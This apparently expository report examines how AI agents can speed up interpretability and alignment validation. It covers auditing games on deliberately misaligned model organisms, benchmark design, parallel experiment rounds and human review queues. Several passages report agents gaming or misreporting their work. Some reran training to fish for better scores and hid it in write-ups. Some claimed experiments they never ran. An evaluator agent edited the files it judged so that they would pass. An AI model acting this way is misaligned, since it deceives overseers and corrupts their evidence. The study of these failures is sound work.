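But both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the misaligned model, so they had already learned about the invented paper. A tool in a real audit would also share the suspect model's knowledge, but a real model may never have read a document that explains its motive. Models trained on documents are also easier to audit, at least in AuditBench. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

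The result has other limits. The team changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This was reasonable, since the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but the new one favours tools that produce it. The autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly looked there instead, and the autoencoder raised their success rate.

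Running more agents makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, but it also makes it harder to choose the right report. If each attempt with the tool has a 13% chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 succeeds 94% of the time. Without the tool, the chance is 3% per attempt and 46% across 20, so extra attempts partly make up for not having the tool. A real audit has no answer key, so someone using the tool would have to recognise the two or three correct reports among the 20.

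### Using human experts as the answer key

Researchers have already worked out how some models perform certain tasks, and an agent can try to reach the same conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent this way on six published circuits. A circuit is the set of components a model uses for a task. The best-known one completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

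Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components and had to explain what each component does. It proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments, read the results and repeated this until it settled on an explanation. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5 judged which of the experts' descriptions each explanation matched. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. It could analyse many components at once, but each round had to wait for the results of the previous one.

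The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude explained a fixed set of experimental results in one pass. On this evidence, a team could have skipped the agent's repeated rounds of experiments. But the scoring covered only final answers, so the agent got no credit for testing whether its explanations held for new kinds of sentence.

The answer key was also unreliable. Published work describes one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When the agent disagreed, Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Whether the label fits is a matter of judgment, and a scoring system that treats it as fact penalises an agent for pointing out the discrepancy.

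Claude may also have known the answers beforehand. When asked directly, it listed the components of the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles from memory. During the experiments, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so nobody would have noticed without asking. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered this circuit. For another task, Claude didn't recall the published circuit but guessed a similar mechanism without running any experiments.

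To see how much the agent relied on evidence, the researchers corrupted the results it received:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's performance dropped sharply once the noise parameter α exceeded 0.7. Noise would have made little difference if Claude had been working purely from memory, so the experiments did matter. Below 0.7, performance barely changed, perhaps because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise or because it remembered the answer.

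In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about natural language autoencoders. They took the four published case studies in which the tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have helped the original researchers, but these cases are weak evidence that it read the causes from the activations.

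Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no experts. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and calculated

distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

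where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the swap leaves the predictions unchanged and grows as they diverge. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column shows how well the score agreed with similarity to the experts' groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent (average) | One pass (average) | Agreement with experts |
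|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

Both systems beat random grouping but mostly fell short of the experts. Every swap is independent, so the measure can be computed in parallel. The largest circuit has 64 heads, or 2,016 pairs. With two swaps per pair and 40 examples per swap, that takes about 160,000 passes through the model. But the measure tests only whether heads belong together, and a correct group can still have a wrong description. It also covers attention heads but not MLPs. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

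Experts' explanations are therefore a poor basis for testing agents quickly. The existing ones are few, cover old and mostly small models, and may be in the agents' training data. A new set would have to stay unpublished, and producing it would take experts about as long as the research that agents are supposed to speed up.

### What a team can build before the checkpoint arrives

| Source of the answer | What takes the time | Ready before the new checkpoint? | Resemblance to a frontier model |
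|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Describing the components | Yes | Very low |
| Synthetic activations | Training dictionaries on them | Yes | Low |
| Experts' explanations | The experts' research | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Organism made from an older model | Two training rounds, with checks | Yes | Moderate |
| Organism made from the new model | The same | Only its training data and tests | High, apart from the planted behaviour |

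Most testbeds can be ready in advance, but they test a method rather than the specific tool the team will use. A dictionary for the new model reads only that model's activations, so the team can't test it on an organism made from Llama. The team needs at least one organism made from the new model, or from an early checkpoint close enough for the tool to transfer.

Agents can write the conversations, documents and test prompts for that organism months before the checkpoint arrives, so only the training has to wait for it. If each of the two training rounds takes 14 hours, the organism is ready in a little over a day, sooner than the dictionary, which takes two days in the assumed campaign. Steps on a frontier model may be much slower. At 30 seconds a step, two rounds of 5,000 steps take three and a half days, while two rounds of 750 take about 12 hours. Training on conversations is therefore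 the better choice for a team short of time, and in AuditBench it also gave the harder test. An outside team can build the organism only if the developer lets it train the model as well as read its activations.

### When the model does something nobody planted

A new model may also behave in a way that no testbed anticipated. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE that edits prompts to find out what causes such behaviour. When they asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After an agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

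CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with a different edit. The answer key consists of the measured effects, not the agent's explanation. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift is at most 15 points.

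An investigation costs $1 to $2, and thousands can run at once. An agent that learns from its results has to run at least some of an investigation's edits in sequence. If it runs them all in sequence and each takes ten minutes, the investigation takes between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. Investigations can't start until the model exists, but they add only hours to the schedule.

Another agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the interpretability tools, which were activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the cause only 0.6%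 of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better on model organisms because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, which an agent can look for. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out. Better tools might still connect that cause to the behaviour, and the test excluded methods that change activations because they come close to running the experiment itself. Even so, success on model organisms is weaker evidence about natural behaviour than it appears.

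Editing prompts also can't establish the right answer in every case. An edit can show that a realistic prompt makes a model behave differently, but not whether the model silently took the original for a test, because the edit may have changed other things. A team could then plant the newly discovered behaviour in a model organism. Agents could write the training conversations in an afternoon, and with 750 steps per round the organism might be ready a day after the discovery. The team would then know whether its tool can find the planted behaviour, but not whether the natural behaviour works the same way inside the model.

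## Running the experiments with many agents

Once a team has a checkpoint, a tool that reads its activations and a testbed for that tool, it can start testing its claim. Agents shorten this step more than any other because they can run many experiments at once. In the assumed campaign, they cut it from 60 days to six. Most of those six days go to a chain of experiments, each of which depends on the previous result.

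### Experiments that can all start at once

To find out which attention heads a model uses to recognise tests, a team can ablate each head separately and measure how much the recognition weakens. If the model has 3,840 heads and each ablation takes 20 seconds, one copy of the model takes about 21 hours, while 40 copies take 32 minutes. Sweeps over thousands of prompts speed up in the same way. So does describing what each feature in a dictionary responds to, since no description depends on another. Khan and colleagues list several attempts to automate such descriptions, including 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues and by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando.

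The speed of a sweep depends more on the number of GPUs than on the number of agents. One agent can write the program that launches all 3,840 ablations, and a second agent would add little. More agents help when the experiments differ so much that each needs its own code.

Sweeps also grow quickly. The same 40 copies would take about 43 days to ablate every pair of heads. A sensible team would ablate single heads first, then only the pairs among the 100 heads that mattered most. The pair sweep would then take about 40 minutes, but it could miss two heads that can each do the other's job, because ablating either one alone changes little. The two sweeps must also run in succession, because nobody can choose the 100 heads until the first has finished.

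### The arithmetic of rounds

When each experiment depends on earlier results,

elapsed time = rounds × (experiment time + thinking time)

Thinking time covers everything an agent does between experiments, including reading results, choosing the next experiment and debugging code. If each experiment is a 30-minute training run, a team can complete at most 48 rounds a day, however many agents it has. An hour of thinking per round reduces that to 16. With eight-hour experiments, the limit is three rounds a day if agents think instantly and 2.7 if they take an hour, so faster thinking makes little difference.

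The 60 days of experiments in the assumed campaign could consist of 72 rounds of 20 hours, each with one hour of thinking and 19 one-hour experiments. A team that runs all 19 experiments at once finishes a round in two hours.

| Change, on top of those above it | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one experiment at a time | 72 | 20 hours | 60 days |
| Run each round's experiments at once | 72 | 2 hours | 6 days |
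| Make the agents think 30 times faster | 72 | 62 minutes | 3.1 days |
| Run two rounds at a time by planning ahead | 36 | 62 minutes | 1.6 days |

Planning ahead works if a round can end in only two ways. The team decides in advance what it would do in either case, and runs both sets of follow-up experiments alongside the first set. It then ignores the set it doesn't need. Two rounds take the time of one, but the team runs 57 experiments instead of 38.

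Looking further ahead requires many more experiments. Ten rounds with two possible results each branch into 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 sets of experiments. A team could run them all at once and finish ten rounds in the time of one, but it would need about a thousand times as many machines for a tenfold speedup.

For example, a team might want to know at which of 1,023 checkpoints a feature first appears. Testing the middle checkpoint rules out half the possibilities, so a team that runs one test per round needs ten rounds. With 31 tests per round it needs two rounds, and with 1,023 it needs one. The first two searches assume that the feature stays once it has appeared. The feature for "man" in Pythia-1B almost disappeared partway through training and then came back, so a binary search could have missed its first appearance.

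Agents also have to foresee the possible results, which would hardly have been possible with Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

### Agents that train models to behave better

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured these quantities experimentally. In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to correct ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

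Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent looked at the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in writing before it had any results. After a monitoring model checked and approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

The agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure, or about 30 per agent. If a search lasted the full 48 hours, each round took about 1.6 hours, less than a third of which was training. Faster agents could have run more rounds, up to 96 if only training took time. Fifty agents with 50 GPUs could have tested 1,500 methods, but still in about 30 rounds.

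The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't neglect any benchmark. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%.

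According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The original targets had 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger models were far smaller than a frontier model.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check reliably caught only score drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

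### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours on average, or about four rounds of 1.6 hours each.

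The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so they had one round while the agents had about 30. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of many quick rounds than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

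### Why interpretability rarely has such a score

Because scoring was automatic, the agents could start a new round without waiting for a person. If someone had needed a day to judge each result, 30 rounds would have taken over a month instead of two days.

The agents could rely on public benchmarks because researchers had already built several for each failure. Chen and colleagues still inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. They also found that training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

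In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that designing such measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work, which is harder to automate because it has no verifiable sign of progress. He expects agents to be able to do much of the remaining empirical work sooner.

Interpretability has scores too, but they often don't measure whether a claim is true. The natural language autoencoder trained on deliberately false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. Agents could therefore spend a thousand rounds improving reconstruction without making the tool's descriptions more truthful. Published explanations are also a poor standard for judging agents' claims, since Haklay and colleagues showed that they can be wrong and that agents may remember them.

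A team can sometimes create a score by turning its claim into predictions, such as what steering with a direction for "this is a test" will do. Agents can check hundreds of these predictions without a person. Someone still has to decide which predictions follow from the claim and whether they would also follow from a different explanation.

### From benchmarks to production models

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is about an earlier experiment that also had a clear score. The agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and they were scored on the share of the performance gap between the two that the training recovered. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five. The agents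 finished only two days faster, although they probably passed 23% long before the end.

A method that does well on such a problem may still fail in a developer's production training, where the models are larger and have gone through other kinds of training. Chen and colleagues tested a setting closer to production by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally uses. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods, and this restriction kept the rounds short.

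In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This is a good sign that agents can work at this scale, but the agent was optimising for the same audit that was used to measure the 65%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models usually go through.

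They expect progress to slow when failures appear only in work that lasts for days. If each experiment takes two days, 30 consecutive rounds take two months, even if the agents think instantly.

### How well agents explain a model's components

In Khan and colleagues' test on small networks that run known programs, an agent first observes how a component behaves and proposes an explanation. It then tests the explanation by intervening on the component, for example by replacing its activation with one from a different input. If the result refutes the explanation, the agent proposes another.

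Different agents could examine all 163 components at once because the method combines the results only at the end. However, each new explanation of a component adds a round.

| Model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
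| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores in the first column make the agents look better than they are. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same role, "mapper", so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. Qwen identified 67% of the roles but could rarely describe what a component did. The description scores are more informative. They are somewhat strict, because Khan and colleagues had two models grade each description and kept the lower grade.

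GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Each failure adds thinking time because the agent has to read the error message and try again. If attempts succeed independently, GPT-5.4 needs about 1.9 attempts on average for working code, compared with 1.1 for Claude. Newer models have since replaced all four, and they probably make fewer coding errors. It is less clear whether they are also better at recognising that an experiment supports a rival explanation.

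### How often agents finish a research task

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, looks at agents across the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the models may have improved less than these numbers suggest.

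Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A validation team needs both skills. Agents can monitor a dictionary's training, but they often fail to write the kind of serving software needed to collect activations from a very large model.

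As in the auditing game, several agents can attempt the same task in parallel. If four independent attempts each have a 46% chance of success, at least one will succeed about nine times out of ten. The benefit is smaller in practice because some of the failed tasks are probably too hard for any copy of the model.

OpenAI's researchers don't seem to use enormous numbers of agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, or about 46 hours, which is equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest time of an average day. These figures don't show how much of the activity was useful.

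### Duplicated work

The more agents a team has, the more likely some of them are to try the same thing. If agents choose independently from 100 equally attractive ideas, five agents try 4.9 different ideas on average, but 100 agents try only 63. Copies of one model try even fewer, because they tend to prefer the same ideas, as Trammell also points out. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

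Some repetition is useful. The agents kept improving the same technique, and those that explored a wider range of ideas did no better. But in 26 of 1,601 cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, which Chen and colleagues counted as cheating.

Agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, which was meant to limit duplication. They closed 23.3% of the sycophancy gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature review lowered the share closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting figures, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the forum's apparent benefit, so that benefit could be noise.

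Chen and colleagues also tried to make agents more original by having a model reject ideas that were not novel enough. The new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks for both failures they tested. In separate behavioural audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Whether better choices reduce the number of rounds

An agent with good judgment could reach an answer in fewer rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a behaviour, and each round has one test with two possible results. If every test splits the remaining explanations in half, the agent needs about ten rounds. If every test splits off only a tenth of them, it needs about 21 on average. Good judgment would therefore roughly halve the elapsed time. It couldn't reduce the number of rounds much below ten unless the tests had more possible results or the team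 ran several at once.

Better starting ideas don't seem to help much when rounds are short. Chen and colleagues began 30 searches from one of the human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. When an experiment takes half an hour, agents lose little time on a bad idea. The choice of starting idea would matter much more if each test required training a new dictionary for days.

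A team can also run too many rounds, as Haklay and colleagues' comparison with a one-pass system suggests. To check for this, it can score the explanations on a testbed after each round and stop when the scores no longer improve.

Better models save researchers time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to speed up a training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. But METR counted only people's active hours, so the result doesn't show how much sooner the work finished or whether it took fewer rounds.

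The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers still complained in interviews about the agents' judgment. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If agents become better at choosing experiments, validation teams will need fewer rounds, but each round will still take at least as long as its slowest experiment.

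## Human review of what the agents claim

Agents can write claims about the model much faster than people can check them. In the assumed campaign, review takes 15 of the 42 days that remain with unlimited agents, more than any other step. Review time depends on how many claims need human review, how many hours each one takes, and how many qualified people are available.

### What a reviewer checks

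Suppose an agent reports that an attention head helps a model recognise tests, because ablating the head halves the model's measured awareness of being tested. A reviewer first has to check whether the code ablated this head, in the right checkpoint, on all the prompts the agent lists, and whether the reported figure came from that run.

The reviewer also has to ask whether the test could have failed. If ablating almost any head halves measured awareness, getting that result for one head is no evidence that the head is special. The evidence must also support the wording of the claim. A result from 50 coding problems might justify saying that the head contributes to recognising coding benchmarks, but not that it is the model's test detector.

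Even a correct and carefully worded finding may be irrelevant to the decision. A developer deciding whether to trust a model's good behaviour in tests needs to know how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and the head may not affect that.

Machines can do much of this review. A program can rerun the code and compare the numbers, and a language model can check the code against the text. An agent can repeat the test on randomly chosen attention heads, where a sound test should find little, but someone has to think of the comparison that would expose a flaw. Missing error bars are easy to flag automatically, but overstated wording is harder. Whether a finding matters to the decision depends on what the developer would do differently because of it, so people have to make most of that judgment.

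Chen and colleagues built some of these checks into their experiments on alignment failures because their agents produced far more methods than people could rerun. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper giving the objective, data and training settings. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. One monitoring model searched the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper omitted something needed to reproduce the run. An agent that edited its code afterwards had to get it approved again. No person had to read each method, but this worked partly because a benchmark the agents never saw was then used to measure how well the methods performed.

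### Tan's argument that review is the bottleneck

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. This branch of interpretability looks for the specific components and steps behind a model's behaviour. Most of its experiments need only a model and some computing power, good software already exists, and researchers can test many claims by changing the model and observing the effect. Tan therefore sees reviewing and trusting the agents' work as the bottleneck, and doesn't expect automation to advance the field unless people also automate some of the evaluation.

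He supports this with failures that someone who read only the agents' reports would miss. Besides the ablations that agents claimed but never ran, he describes agents that claimed to have shown what causes a behaviour using checks that can't establish a cause. In a project on sentences like the one about Mary and John, the agent's "validation" never ran the model. It only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started from, so it could not have shown the circuit to be wrong. In *MechEvalAgent*, a blog post on the same work, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) conclude that the agents know words such as "ablation" and "causality" but not the procedures behind them.

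These examples come from 2025, and newer agents probably make such mistakes less often. But the mistakes weren't isolated at the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which about 80% of coding agents' research tasks contained fabricated or invalidated results.

Evidence from AI research as a whole suggests that human review does not slow it much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That would be surprising if a person had to check every result before work could continue. But teams trying to improve capabilities can often train a model and measure its score, and interpretability has few such scores.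 Tan could therefore still be right that review slows validation.

### How fast the queue grows

Suppose agents produce 200 claims a week, each claim takes a person three hours to review, and the team has 100 reviewer-hours a week. The team can then review about 33 claims a week, so the backlog grows by about 167 a week. After ten weeks it contains about 1,667 claims, which would take 50 weeks to clear even if the agents stopped producing new ones.

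| Arrangement | New claims a week | Reviewed a week | Backlog after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 33 | 1,667 |
| Twice as many agents | 400 | 33 | 3,667 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 200 | 67 | 1,333 |
| Machine checks cut review to one hour | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Machine checks also discard half the claims | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Doubling the number of agents more than doubles the backlog. The last arrangement keeps up without extra reviewers, but only if the team can rely on the machine checks.

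The team could instead review a random sample to estimate how often the agents are wrong. If a share p of claims is false, the chance that 33 randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)³³, which equals 5% when p is 8.7%. So if the reviewers find no errors in a week's sample, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 9%, and the agents could be producing 17 false claims a week.

To lower the bound to 1%, reviewers would need to check 299 claims and find no errors, which would take nine weeks. The agents would also have to stay equally reliable for that long, and a developer may well replace them with a newer model before then.

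A random sample gives the overall error rate, but a release decision may depend on only a few claims. If ten of the 200 matter, the team can review all ten in 30 hours. In the other 70 hours, it can review 23 of the remaining claims, chosen at random. If those are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate for the rest is about 12%. This seems a good trade, because an error in a claim that nobody uses does little harm.

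Several reviewers can read different claims at once, so with enough of them the reading would take an afternoon. But reviewers usually have questions, and one may ask for a control experiment, wait for the agent to run it and return to the claim the next day. Three such questions take one day if the reviewer asks them together, but three days if they arise one after another, however fast the agent answers. Agents can help by including the obvious control experiments with each claim.

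### An agent that checks interpretability research

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested how much of the checking an agent can do. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It receives a project's plan, code, data and report, and separate agents answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Some compare the plan, the results and the conclusions. Others run the code or test whether the finding also holds for a new example or another model. One agent repeats the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the report, so it can't copy the numbers. Another compares the new results with the original ones, allowing a difference of up to 5%.

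Bai and colleagues applied the system to 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, of which ten replicated known findings and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from published human research. Three human experts used the same checklist, with one expert reviewing each project.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 faults the experts found and reported 51 that they missed. According to its results, more than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and human researchers' code often failed to run too.

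Running the code revealed things that a reader would have missed. In one project, an agent calculated its main measure from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer didn't notice. The agent's figure was 0.66, but the figure for the full dataset was 0.72. Another human reviewer criticised an agent for switching models without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only when the first model failed to load.

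Other faults were visible in the results. One agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had preserved −4.2% of the model's original performance. A human expert caught a subtler case that MechEvalAgent missed. An agent had presented a neuron's effect of +0.13 as support for a general finding, but the figure came from a translation task alone, not the average over all tasks.

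When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, or let it see only the report, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. It gave too many projects failing grades. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that an AI reviewer that reads only papers can't be trusted on its own.

The human experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, from one hour for a replication to 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for agents' projects and about an hour for human ones. With enough computing power, it could check all 200 assumed weekly claims in parallel, in about half an hour.

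### Who validates the evaluator

The agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds because, by MechEvalAgent's count, projects passed 75% to 79% of the checks on average. An evaluator that approved everything would also agree with people most of the time. A more informative figure is the 77% of expert-identified faults that MechEvalAgent caught.

Some of the 51 extra faults are also debatable. MechEvalAgent often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts did not, and it agreed with them on that check only 30% to 40% of the time. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were authors of the study.

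These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many faults everyone missed. If all the reported faults are real and MechEvalAgent catches 77% of faults whether or not people notice them, the 118 it found imply that about 153 exist. People and MechEvalAgent together found 138, so both missed about 15. The true number missed is probably higher, because faults that are hard for people to see are often hard for a model to see too.

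People found 87 of the 138 known faults, or 63%. If the reviewers in the assumed queue miss false claims at the same rate, finding none in a sample of 33 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 14% instead of 9%.

Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files they were judging to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. After Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tightened the instructions, it still tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. The team therefore ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if all three runs passed it.

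Tan says his team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. Experts' published explanations can't serve as an answer key because some are wrong and models may have memorized them. One option is to plant faults in sound projects and count how many the evaluator finds. If it finds all of 50 planted faults, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%. Agents can prepare the faults before the campaign starts, so this doesn't lengthen the critical path. As with model organisms, though, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

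### Two cases where experts read the results

Even a task with an automatic score can need careful review. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way to improve a model after pretraining. For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

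Both models implied they had succeeded. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. Comparing scores after similar training times and excluding gains from breaking the rules reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both models also described mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they had built on. Owen and Bye report that researchers had to check every result.

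A program could have counted the reruns in the logs. Judging that a method was not really new would have been harder to automate, because it takes knowledge of the field. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised. It did not cite the source.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a task with no score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar inputs. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU time. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

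The agents did all the engineering without help, and a search of their logs and code found no significant cheating. The original authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful internal signal exists. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The code did what the report described, but the experiments couldn't support such a broad conclusion. A safety team could make the same mistake by testing six directions in a model's activations and reporting that the model has no representation of being tested.

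AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The reviewers listed serious and minor faults side by side, so the agents treated them as about equally serious. A person who can say which two of 30 objections are fatal may save the agents several rounds.

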